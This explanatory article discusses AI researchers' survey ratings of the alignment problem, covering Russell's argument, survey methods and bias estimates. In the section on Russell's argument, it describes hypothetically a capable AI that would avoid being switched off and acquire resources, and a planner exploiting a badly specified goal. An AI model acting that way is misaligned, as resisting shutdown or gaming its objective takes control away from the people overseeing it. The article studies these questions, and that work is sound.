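# How AI researchers rate the importance, difficulty and value of work on the alignment problem

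## The alignment problem and the three judgments researchers are asked to make

The alignment problem is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to pursue what people want, not merely the literal goal they gave it. Technical work on this problem is called alignment research. It is part of AI safety research, the wider effort to reduce risks from AI systems, which also includes policy research and the mathematical verification of software.

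AI researchers have disagreed for years about whether the alignment problem matters, how hard it is, and whether they should work on it now. The main record of their opinions is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some participants read a short argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and then rate the problem's importance, its difficulty and the value of working on it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that most respondents to the 2023 survey thought the problem very important and harder than other problems in AI, but did not generally think it more valuable to work on. The argument they read and the answers they could choose from explain this apparent contradiction.

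### A delivery planner with one goal

Suppose a delivery company buys software to plan its drivers' shifts and gives it the single goal of delivering as many parcels per shift as possible. A shift lasts ten hours, and a driver delivers 20 parcels an hour. The company would like drivers to have about an hour of breaks, but nobody wrote that into the goal. The highest-scoring plan has no breaks and delivers 200 parcels, while a plan with an hour of breaks delivers only 180.

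The software correctly followed the company's instructions, but they did not capture what the company wanted. Better software would not help, because it would fill with parcels the forty minutes that a worse planner might have left unused, giving the driver a break. The company can add a rule about rest, but the easiest way to save time would then be something else it forgot to rule out, such as speeding or throwing parcels over fences.

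### Russell's argument

Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, made the general case in 2014. He was replying to *The Myth Of AI*, a conversation in the online magazine Edge in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier had dismissed fears of AI as mythology. ESPAI participants read an abridged version of Russell's reply, which AI Impacts also hosts on a separate page, *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*.

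Russell begins by setting aside the idea that machines might become conscious. His concern is their ability to make high-quality decisions, where "quality" has a technical meaning. A utility function *U* gives every possible outcome a number. For each available action *a*, the system adds up those numbers, weighting each by the probability that the action leads to that outcome:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(outcome | *a*) × U(outcome)

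A high-quality decision is one with a high total, whether or not *U* is a sensible function. Russell's original sentence adds that the human designer presumably specifies *U*, and this clause appears in the copy of his text kept by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford. The survey version omits that clause.

His first premise is that the function may not match human values, which are at best very difficult to define. For the delivery company, *U* was the number of parcels.

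The second premise is that any sufficiently capable system will tend to protect its own existence and acquire physical and computing resources, because these help with almost any task. This doesn't require a wish to live. If a delivery route planner could predict the effects of being switched off, it would calculate that fewer parcels would be delivered, and a plan that avoided the switch-off would score higher. Ordinary route planners can't make such plans, so this premise concerns much more capable machines.

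Russell writes that a system optimizing a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, will often push the other variables to extreme values. The delivery example has two variables, hours of driving and hours of rest, and the objective depends only on driving. Rest goes to zero because it competes with driving for the same ten hours. Without that competition, the software would have no reason to push rest in either direction, so the effect is common but not universal. If people care about one of the neglected variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. Russell compares this to the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

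The survey's summary leaves out Russell's further argument that a highly capable decision maker connected to the internet could have an irreversible impact on humanity, and that the field should change its goals accordingly. Participants have therefore read about an undesirable solution, but not a catastrophe, when they answer the three questions.

### The three questions

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* use the same wording for the three questions. Participants rate importance by answering "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?", value by answering "How valuable is it to work on this problem today ...", and difficulty by answering "How hard do you think this problem is compared to other problems in AI?" Each question has five possible answers.

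| Importance | Value | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No, not a real problem | Much less valuable | Much easier |
| No, not an important problem | Less valuable | Easier |
| Yes, a moderately important problem | As valuable as other problems | As hard as other problems |
| Yes, a very important problem | More valuable | Harder |
| Yes, among the most important problems in the field | Much more valuable | Much harder |

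The three scales work differently. Importance is mostly an absolute judgment, since a researcher can call every problem in the field very important without contradicting herself, and only the top answer requires a comparison. Every answer about value or difficulty is a comparison. On the value scale, "less valuable" means that an hour would do more good on some other AI problem, not that the work is worthless. Only the value question specifies a time, "today."

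In a separate ESPAI question, participants judge whether society should prioritize AI safety research as a whole more or less than it currently does. Their answers are relative to the present level of effort, so someone who thinks hardly anybody works on safety can consistently answer "more" and still rate the alignment problem only "as valuable as other problems".

### One researcher, three answers

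AI Impacts did not define "value". A researcher who works on machine translation for rare languages could roughly estimate the value of her work by multiplying what a solution would be worth by how much a year of her work raises the chance of finding it.

Suppose a researcher thinks solving the alignment problem would be worth 100 units and good translation for rare languages 10, so she ticks "very important" for alignment. She also rates it much harder. She thinks a year of her work would raise the chance of success by two percentage points on translation but only a tenth of a point on alignment, because the systems that worry Russell don't exist yet and she would have nothing to test her ideas on. The expected value of that year is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 units on translation and 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 on alignment. She therefore ticks "less valuable" for alignment, which is consistent with her other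 two answers.

Now suppose that a few years later she can run experiments on systems that exploit badly written goals. A year's work on alignment now adds 0.3 of a point. The problem is as important to her as before and still much harder than translation, but she now rates work on it "more valuable". A survey that recorded only importance would not have shown this change.

Difficulty can also raise the value rating. A researcher who expects the problem to take thirty years, and powerful systems to arrive in twenty, has a reason to start early because the problem is hard. A colleague who thinks the problem only moderately important may still find it more valuable to work on if so few people have tried that easy results remain. So a value rating can't be inferred from the importance and difficulty ratings alone, because it also depends on when the researcher expects powerful systems and what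 she thinks she could usefully do before then.

### Who counts as an AI researcher

ESPAI defines a researcher as someone who has recently published at a leading venue. The 2016 and 2022 surveys used two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR, collected the names of people who had published there in 2022, and found email addresses for 92% of them. One paper is enough to qualify, so the population ranges from doctoral students to people with more than 10,000 citations. Most of them work on something other than safety.

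Other studies and statements draw on staff at the companies that build the most capable models. This group only partly overlaps with the conference authors, because engineers can receive the ESPAI invitation if they publish at a conference such as NeurIPS but not if their employers keep their work private.

Specialists, whose job is to reduce risks from AI, are a small part of the ESPAI sample. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods reports that in 2023 only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which gives a rough upper limit on the specialists' share. The distinction matters most for the value rating, because a specialist who calls alignment research valuable is endorsing a choice they have already made, while a conference author who gives the same answer is rating somebody else's problem as at least as valuable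 as the ones most of the field works on.

### Opinion before 2016

The British AI pioneer Donald Michie touched on the subject indirectly in a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered a question about an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*).

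The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences connected with artificial general intelligence (AI that would match people in every area), members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people contacted, 170 answered. On average, they gave an 18% probability to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome for humanity, meaning an existential catastrophe, and a further 13% to a bad one.

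The groups behind the average gave different estimates. Participants in the general-intelligence conferences gave the extreme outcome a 24% chance, the most cited authors 8% and the Greek researchers 6%. Two thirds of the answers came from people who had attended events that Müller or Bostrom had organized or hosted, so the average leans toward the more worried groups. Some people refused to take part, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, who called the survey biased and "a waste of time".

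Müller and Bostrom asked when high-level machine intelligence would arrive and how good or bad its effects would be, but they didn't ask about alignment. Respondents who expected a good outcome might have thought the alignment problem wasn't real, or was easy, or was very hard but certain to be solved in time. We can't tell from the survey results which of these views they held.

Public argument in 2014 and 2015 came closer to the three judgments but usually did not distinguish between them. Lanier's objection on Edge was about importance. He imagined cheap drones that hunt people down, and argued that it makes no difference whether teenagers or an algorithm launch them, because the harm comes from the device acting in the physical world. He called worrying about the algorithm a "massive misdirection". A researcher who agreed would choose one of the two "No" answers.

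The best-known statement on the other side was *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced it on 11 January 2015. Its signatories, including the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, declared that AI systems "must do what we want them to do" and that research towards this goal was "both important and timely". This amounts to a high rating for importance and something close to a rating for value, but signatories did not have to say which other research should get lower priority. The letter also covered law, economics and computer security, so signing it did not specifically endorse alignment research.

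Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the dismissal that people remember. In an interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, which Robohub reposted on 27 February 2015, he said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said overpopulation there might one day be a serious problem, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". Taken literally, this is a low rating of the work's value that leaves the problem's importance open. He put the danger hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away. Higginbotham (2016), *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reports that he repeated the comparison at a conference in San Francisco in March 2016, again about "killer robots". In a written version, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng went further.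 He saw no realistic path to AI threatening humanity, and thought such fears were already leading policy makers to misallocate resources. In all three places he was rejecting the idea of a machine that turns evil, which is more or less the picture Russell had set aside in his opening sentence.

In a 2015 answer to a question that Edge put to its contributors, Russell called research on value alignment well worth pursuing. He thought it would not be easy in practice, since people are inconsistent and their values differ by region, but he did not think it intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works. He disagreed with Ng about timing, arguing that household robots and self-driving cars would soon need a good grasp of human values, so useful work did not have to wait for superhuman machines. He also distrusted confident predictions that such machines were centuries away,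 noting that less than 24 hours separated Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy from Leo Szilárd's idea for a nuclear chain reaction. He and Ng mainly disagreed about whether any productive work could be done yet, which is a question about value.

Nobody could tell from essays and open letters how many ordinary researchers agreed with either of them. AI Impacts made the same point when it presented its 2016 results, noting that voiced opinions alone don't reveal whether they come from a loud minority or from the visible part of a much larger group.

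## The repeated survey of conference authors, 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts designed the Expert Survey on Progress in AI to fill that gap. The organization wrote to authors at leading venues whether or not they had spoken publicly about risk, and it kept most questions the same across waves. Its leader, Katja Grace, has run the survey four times.

| Wave | Whom AI Impacts invited | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
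| 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 |
| June to August 2022 | A random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 | 738 |
| October 2023 | Authors at six venues in 2022 | 2,778 |
| December 2024 | Authors at the same six venues in 2023 | 1,580 |

In 2022 AI Impacts invited only half of the authors because it split its list of addresses with another survey team. The response rate was 17% that year and 15% in 2023. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that 19,874 invitations to the fourth wave brought in 2,052 answers, a rate of 10%. AI Impacts then removed nearly a quarter of the respondents, whom it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

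AI Impacts published its report on that wave, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. The organization describes the survey as the largest of AI researchers at the time, which seems inconsistent with its own count of 2,778 respondents a year earlier. Respondents answered in December 2024, so even the newest wave is almost two years old and can't show how researchers reacted to events in 2025 or 2026.

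Every wave draws a new sample, a design called a repeated cross-section. It can show that the share of authors holding an opinion has grown, but not that any particular author changed her mind, because newcomers with different views would produce the same increase.

### Payment and random assignment

Before the main mailing in 2023, AI Impacts tested the effect of payment by offering 5% of the people on its list $50, or a donation of the same size, and another 5% nothing. The paid group answered at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everybody, including the unpaid pilot group. It put the median time to finish the survey at 16 minutes, which works out at nearly $190 an hour. The payment was meant to attract people who don't much care about the future of AI and would otherwise have deleted the email. For the same reason, the invitation described the topic only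 as "the future of AI progress". Sampling statistics can't show whether this was enough to make the respondents resemble the people who didn't reply.

AI Impacts keeps the survey short by giving each participant a random selection of the questions. In 2023 it asked every participant about the long-run effect of advanced AI on humanity and analyzed 2,704 answers. Most other questions went to random subsets of participants. The main question about human-level AI received 1,714 usable answers, a list of worrying scenarios 1,345, and a question about other people's misunderstandings 671. Each of 39 forecasts about specific tasks, such as folding laundry, has about 250 answers.

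Because questions were assigned at random, the people who received a given question should resemble the whole group of respondents, apart from chance differences. But almost every result comes from fewer people than the headline total. The question about safety research had 167 answers in 2016 and 263 in 2022, fewer than half of the respondents in either year. Interpreting a change of a few points therefore requires knowing how much the figures could vary by chance.

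### Whether society should prioritize safety research

In its question about society's priorities, AI Impacts gave four examples of safety research: making machine-learning algorithms easier for people to interpret, for the sake of safety; research on long-term existential risks; mathematical verification adapted to AI; and policy research on how to maximize the public benefits of AI. It excluded work aimed mainly at improving what AI systems can do. The five possible answers ran from "much less" to "much more".

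In 2016, nearly half of respondents wanted society to give safety more priority, and only 11% thought it already gave too much. Grace and colleagues report the first three waves in the October 2025 *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* version of their paper, and Portfolio reports the fourth.

| Wave | People answering | "More" or "much more" | Change since the previous wave, with 95% interval |
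|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 167 | 49% | |
| 2022 | 263 | 68% | +19 points (+10 to +28) |
| 2023 | 1,329 | 70% | +2 points (−4 to +8) |
| 2024 | at most 1,580 | 72% | +2 points (−1 to +5, or wider) |

The intervals are a calculation from the published shares and counts. The first one goes as follows. For a share *p* among *n* people, the standard error, a measure of how far the share would typically stray from the true value by luck, is

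SE = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error is √(0.49 × 0.51 / 167) = 0.039, or 3.9 points, for 2016 and √(0.68 × 0.32 / 263) = 0.029, or 2.9 points, for 2022. Because the two samples are separate, the standard error of the difference is √(0.039² + 0.029²), or about 4.8 points. The observed rise was 68 − 49 = 19 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 × 4.8 = 9.4 points to either side, from about 10 to about 28 points, well above zero.

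The same calculation for the two later changes gives intervals that include zero. For 2024 it assumes that all 1,580 respondents received the question, and if fewer did, the interval is wider. Support for more safety research therefore rose sharply between 2016 and 2022, but the later increases are too small to distinguish from chance.

This timing is a little surprising. The share of researchers who wanted more emphasis on safety rose only from 68% to 70% in the fourteen months after AI Impacts closed the 2022 survey on 3 August. One might have expected a larger change, because in that period OpenAI released ChatGPT, the public discovered chatbots, two widely publicized open letters warned about AI, and governments began to discuss regulation.

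It is still a weaker test of opinion than the value rating, partly because "more" covers very different wishes. One respondent might believe that 1% of AI research is about safety and want 2%, while another might want half the field to switch to it, and both would choose the same answer or neighboring ones. A respondent who answers "more valuable" to the value question, by contrast, is also saying that something else is less valuable.

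The baseline, the present level of effort, also changes. If safety work grew over these years, a respondent whose idea of the right amount never changed would become less likely to answer "more". In that case, the flat line after 2022 could even hide a rise in how much safety research respondents want. Or respondents may have had no clear idea of the present level, in 2016 or later.

The category is also broad, so a respondent can want more policy research or more interpretable algorithms and have no interest in Russell's problem. In 2023 AI Impacts gave half of the participants an additional example, identifying and reducing bias in AI models. Grace and colleagues found practically no difference between the two halves (*p* = 0.56), which suggests that participants were responding to the general idea of safety more than to the listed examples.

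Finally, more safety research is popular partly because participants don't have to say what they would give up for it. They were divided when AI Impacts asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2024, according to Portfolio, 34% preferred faster progress, 29% the current speed and 34% slower progress, with the share choosing "much slower" up from 5% to 9% in a year. A researcher can consistently want more safety research without wanting slower progress, and at least half of the 72% who wanted more safety research held both opinions, assuming that the people who received the two questions had similar views.

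### The three ratings of Russell's problem

In 2016 about two thirds of respondents thought that Russell's argument pointed at a problem of at least moderate importance, and about a third thought the problem at least as valuable to work on as other problems in AI. AI Impacts called this broad support for "the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments". That seems fair for the premises but is generous for the conclusions, because Russell concluded that the field should change its goals, and about two thirds of respondents rated work on his problem as less valuable than work on other problems.

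At least about a third of the 2016 respondents called the problem at least moderately important and also rated work on it less valuable than other work. Out of every 300 respondents, about 200 gave the first answer and about 200 gave the second. Only 100 did not call the problem important, so at least 100 of the low value ratings came from people who did. This assumes that nearly everyone who rated importance also rated value, which is likely because the questions came as a set. The gap between importance and value therefore can't be explained by one group of researchers caring about the problem and a different group dismissing it.

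For the later waves, Grace and colleagues state a few shares of respondents in the main text of the journal article and plot the full distributions in a bar chart. The table lists the shares that they and AI Impacts state in text.

| Rating | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | About two thirds: at least "moderately important" | Higher than in 2016 | 41% "very important", 13% "among the most important problems in the field" |
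| Value | About one third: at least "as valuable as other problems" | Higher than in 2016 | Not generally "more valuable" than other problems |
| Difficulty | Lower than in 2022 | Higher than in 2016 | 36% "harder", 21% "much harder" |

All three ratings rose between 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues write that the later respondents found the problem more important, more urgent and more difficult. "Urgent" evidently refers to the question about the value of working on the problem today. The answers in 2022 and 2023 followed the same pattern.

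At first, two thirds of respondents rated work on alignment as less valuable than work on other problems, so the value rating could rise a long way and still leave the typical respondent at "as valuable" or lower. Moving from "less valuable" to "as valuable" is a considerable change of opinion, but it doesn't give researchers a reason to leave their current topic.

In 2023, the top two importance answers together drew 54% of responses, and the top two difficulty answers drew 57%. If the Russell questions drew as many answers as that year's question about safety research (1,329), the margin of error is about 2.7 points and both shares are clear majorities. The importance share would stop being a clear majority with fewer than about 600 respondents, and the difficulty share with fewer than about 200. These results fit poorly with the idea that most AI researchers regard alignment as a trivial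 engineering problem that will solve itself.

The share of respondents choosing the highest importance answer, "among the most important problems in the field", may have changed differently from the shares choosing the other answers. Second-hand figures, from an online forum comment quoting a talk, put it at 5% in 2016 and 20% in 2022. Grace and colleagues also describe a rise, but their main text doesn't confirm its size. If the 20% figure is right, the share fell seven points to 13% in 2023, which would exceed sampling error if roughly 150 or more people answered in 2022. The most emphatic opinion would then have peaked before the public debate about AI risk took off in 2023. That would be odd, but answers to a better-documented question about catastrophe moved in the same direction over the same period.

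The comparison of the three ratings stops at 2023 because Portfolio's account of the 2024 wave gives no figures for Russell's three questions. The account does cover the dates, the extinction question, safety research and the speed of progress.

The nearest substitute for 2024 is a list of scenarios, for each of which participants said how much concern it deserved over the next thirty years. According to Portfolio, 46% thought that a powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 43% said so of an AI that causes a catastrophe. Large parts of the sample took such scenarios seriously, but they worried far more about other things:

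| Scenario deserving substantial or extreme concern | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% | 83% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% | 77% |

Between 69% and 72% of respondents in 2024 were concerned about dangerous groups obtaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, about authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, and about growing inequality. Someone can cause each of these harms with an AI that does exactly what its user wants. A respondent who ranks them first could reasonably call alignment an important problem but work on something else, although answers to the scenario question can't confirm that she reasons this way. The question doesn't separate a scenario's severity from its likelihood, as Grace and colleagues point out, and it isn't about research.

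AI Impacts also asked to what extent people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstandings of AI research. In 2023, 11% answered "almost entirely" and 44% "to a large extent", compared with 11% and 48% in 2022. A majority therefore thought the concerns came largely from misunderstanding, and a majority in the same survey also called Russell's problem at least very important. These results are compatible, because the question was about "people's concerns", and respondents may well have been thinking of journalists and filmgoers rather than Russell when they answered it.

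The 2016 answers support that reading. That year, 74 participants described what they considered the most important misunderstandings about AI. Thirteen, the largest group, said that people underestimate how far away general AI is at the present rate of progress. Eleven objected to the idea that AI will control us or come into conflict with us, seven thought people were too influenced by fiction, and six said that people expect AI to be human-like or sentient. Russell had explicitly set aside the last of these. The complaint about distance is relevant to his argument, however, because it is a reason to think that work on the problem can wait.

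### Forecast dates for human-level AI

If the reason to wait on alignment work was that advanced AI seemed far off, that reason weakened considerably over the eight years. AI Impacts asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It told participants to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

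AI Impacts calculates the date it publishes from the participants' answers. Half of the participants gave the number of years until the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years, such as 10, 20 and 40. For each person, the analysts fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, through the three points, which gave a probability for every year. They then averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reaches 50%.

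Suppose only two people took part. For 2040, one gives a probability of 85% and the other 5%, an average of 45%. For 2045, they give 90% and 10%, an average of 50%. The published date would be 2045, even though the first person expected the machines long before then and the second long after. A date like 2047 therefore summarizes widely differing forecasts and may not match anyone's own.

| Year with a 50% chance | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
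|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Every occupation fully automatable | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |

For 2022, AI Impacts first published 2059 in the first row, then changed it to 2060 after small corrections to the code and the data cleaning. The date hardly moved in the six years between the first two waves. It then moved 13 years earlier in the next fourteen months, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. The time remaining until the date fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024.

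The large shift in forecasts between 2022 and 2023 is bigger than sampling error. Grace and colleagues tested it among the participants who named years for given probabilities and obtained *p* = 0.0001. Participants who instead gave probabilities for given years have always produced later dates. In 2023 their forecast was 34 years away, compared with 17 for the other group, but this was still less than the 37 years that both groups together gave in 2022.

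The second row of the table needs some caution. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, yet in every wave respondents expected machines to reach the second milestone more than half a century after the first. Nobody has a good explanation. The forecasts for individual tasks also moved much less. Between 2022 and 2023, 21 of 32 moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year. Respondents seem to have revised their general picture of AI far more than their expectations for individual tasks.

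Respondents in 2023 still did not generally rate work on alignment as more valuable than work on other problems, although the expected date of powerful systems had moved 13 years earlier since the 2022 survey. The value rating depends partly on that date, so it should have risen sharply. Either powerful systems still seemed far enough away for alignment to wait, or researchers were basing their ratings on something else.

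### The chance of extinction

Expectations of disaster did not simply follow the forecast dates for human-level AI. In every wave from 2016 to 2023, participants divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad (such as human extinction). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported medians from the first wave of 20% for extremely good and 5% for extremely bad. The median for extremely good had fallen to 10% by 2022 and stayed there in 2023, while the median for extremely bad was 5% in all three waves.

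Answers changed in ways the median doesn't show. The share of participants who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and the average probability fell from 14% to 9%. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, the 95% interval for the ten-point fall is about 5 to 15 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. This drop is better documented than a fall in the top importance answer, and makes such a fall more believable. The forecast dates moved nearer over the same fourteen months.

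AI Impacts has also asked directly for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each participant sees one of several versions of the question. The version about future AI advances in general had a median of 5% in both 2022 and 2023. The version about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI, which is close to what Russell worries about, had a median of 10% in both years.

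Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so the second probability can't logically be higher than the first. Yet in 2023 the average was 16.2% for the general version and 19.4% for the narrower one, a larger gap than sampling error would produce. No participant saw both versions, so no individual was inconsistent here, but mentioning loss of control apparently made the catastrophe easier to imagine. A third version, first asked in 2023, limited the general question to the next 100 years, and its average was 14.4%.

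The median answer to the general version doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the change in responses behind it was modest. People answer such questions in round numbers, and 5% and 10% are common choices. In 2023, 47% of those who received the general version answered 10% or more, so the median stayed at 5%. An increase of three or four percentage points in that share is enough to move the median to 10%.

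The average for that version rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered in 2024 gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. In 2023, about 47% gave at least 10%, weighting the three versions by the number of people who answered each. The rise of about four points has a margin of error of about three, if AI Impacts divided the versions among participants in similar proportions both times. Researchers had probably become slightly more worried by the end of 2024, but not nearly twice as worried.

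## How far the survey's shifts can be trusted

Conference authors rated alignment higher in 2023 than in 2016, and random sampling error can't explain most of the increase. Many researchers may have changed their minds, but the ratings could also have risen even if nobody did, because worried researchers had become more willing to reply or made up more of the mailing list. If the questions are leading, the ratings may have been too high in both years.

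### The people who didn't answer

In 2023, AI Impacts received 1,322 answers to the importance question, and 54% of them were one of the top two ratings. About 85% of the researchers it had invited sent no answers at all. If *s* is the share of this silent group who would have chosen one of the top two ratings, the share among everyone invited is

0.15 × 0.54 + 0.85 × *s*

In 2023, 54% of respondents gave the majority answer. If none of the people who didn't respond would have given it, the true figure is 8%, and if all of them would have, it is 93%. The response rate in 2024 was about 10%, so the 72% of respondents who wanted more priority for safety research that year could correspond to anything from 7% to 97% of those invited. These extremes are implausible, but the 2023 majority becomes a minority if just 49% of the people who didn't respond would have given that answer, instead of 54%.

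Commenters argued about the response rate under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a forum post that summarized the results. One, with the username lilly, thought that unconcerned researchers had probably ignored the invitation, and pointed out that many medical journals reject surveys with response rates below 60%. Even with a 60% response rate, the same calculation would still give a range of 32% to 72%.

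Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied with an estimate of how large the bias could be. About 40% of respondents gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 10% chance. If people with that opinion had been three times as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share would be about 20%. He found a factor of three, or even two, implausibly large, because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. Response rates differed between demographic groups by a factor of at most about 1.5. A bias of that size would put the true share at 30% or 50%, depending on its direction.

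The same reasoning works for the Russell questions. If people who hold an opinion are *k* times as likely to answer as people who don't, and a share *a* of respondents hold it, its share among everyone invited is

*a* / (*a* + *k* × (1 − *a*))

The table applies this to three results from 2023. The last column shows that 31% of respondents rated work on the problem "more valuable" or "much more valuable" than other work in AI.

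| How likely people with the opinion were to answer, compared with others | "Very important" or higher | At least "moderately important" | "More valuable" or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds as likely | 64% | 90% | 40% |
| Equally likely | 54% | 86% | 31% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 44% | 80% | 23% |
| Twice as likely | 37% | 75% | 18% |
| Three times as likely | 28% | 67% | 13% |

The majority for "very important" would disappear if researchers who held that view were about 1.2 times as likely to answer the survey as those who didn't. For the much larger majority for "at least moderately important", the factor would have to be about six. If worried researchers did answer more often, the value rating is lower across the field than in the sample, so this bias can't explain why most respondents did not rate alignment as more valuable than other work.

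### Evidence about the silent group

AI Impacts kept its invitation vague and paid people to answer, which should have limited any bias from who chose to respond. But according to Grace and colleagues, the emails linked to earlier waves of the survey and gave some of the researchers' names and affiliations, so they were not perfectly neutral. In 2022 Grace tested different logos and affiliations on small batches of invitations. Initial response rates were 8% or 9% for every logo, and any differences between affiliations looked like noise. She calls the trial informal because she was changing other parts of the email at the same time.

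Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, 492 answered nothing. They could see at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction, so most of them probably didn't leave because they objected to that topic. If all 492 had left because they thought Russell's problem unimportant, counting them would lower the 54% to 46%.

In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end of the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts argues that researchers who dislike questions about risk would have quit when they reached them, and since hardly anybody did, few are likely to have declined the survey because they expected such questions. This is reasonable, although someone who has already answered several questions and is about to earn $50 has a stronger reason to continue than someone deciding whether to open an email.

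Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about 369 randomly chosen respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. Such imbalances matter only if the groups disagree strongly. For example, if 30% of non-respondents and 18% of respondents worked in industry, and industry researchers were ten percentage points less likely to call the problem very important, the imbalance would distort the overall result by only about one point. The comparison can't detect whether people worried about the subject were more likely to respond than others of the same age, sex and employer.

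The most obvious concern is that specialists in AI risk were overrepresented. Grace has acknowledged that they are probably more likely to take part, and a handful of people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had received the invitation. But only the 10.3% of respondents with a particular interest in the subject are likely to be specialists. Even if all of them gave Russell's problem a top rating, 49% of the other respondents would have done so too.

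Other people refuse because they dislike the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says that he read the questions and declined because many of them took the perspective of people who expect AI to destroy humanity. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she doesn't generally respond when strangers email her to ask for more work.

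In 2024 AI Impacts gave people a link to explain why they were declining the survey. Only 12 did so, and two of them mentioned fearing consequences of such research, such as advocacy for slowing AI down. Grace's rough guess is that one in ten nonrespondents refuse because of their opinions, though she thinks the real share is probably smaller. If a tenth of nonrespondents had refused because they dismissed Russell's problem, and the rest agreed with the respondents, the 54% would become 49%.

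"About half" is therefore a safer description than "a majority" of how many conference authors thought the problem very important in 2023.

### The check on people who had thought little about the subject

Grace's most direct argument against bias concerns respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. These respondents are unlikely to have taken a 15-minute survey out of worry about AI risk. Their median probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

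This is good evidence that specialists did not create the 5% figure, but it gives little information about the Russell ratings. The median is also a poor way to detect bias, because a moderate excess of worried people among the respondents could leave it unchanged. Respondents choose 5% so often that in 2023 the median was 5% on two versions of the question, although 47% gave a chance of at least 10% on one version and 41% did on the other.

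People who had thought more about the subject gave a higher median, 9%. An appendix to the paper reports a much larger gap, with 71% of those who had thought a lot giving "extremely bad" outcomes a probability above 10%, against 34% of those who had thought little. That gap can't be right as printed, because another table in the same appendix gives both groups a median of 5% for that outcome. More thought probably goes with more concern, but the size and cause of the difference are uncertain. Thinking about AI risk may make people worry, or worried people may think about it more.

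Grace and colleagues do not break down the Russell ratings by how much respondents had thought about the subject. But they asked every respondent about this, and AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers. If the file keeps each person's answers together, as such files normally do, anyone can run the same check on the three ratings. Perhaps 300 of the 1,322 people who rated importance had thought little about the subject, which is enough to detect a gap of about seven points or more.

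### Could non-response have produced the changes?

Christiano also argued that non-response distorts comparisons between questions and between years less than it distorts the figures for a single year. If worried researchers are always 1.5 times as likely to answer, every wave exaggerates their number by a similar amount, and the trend is still roughly right unless the bias grows.

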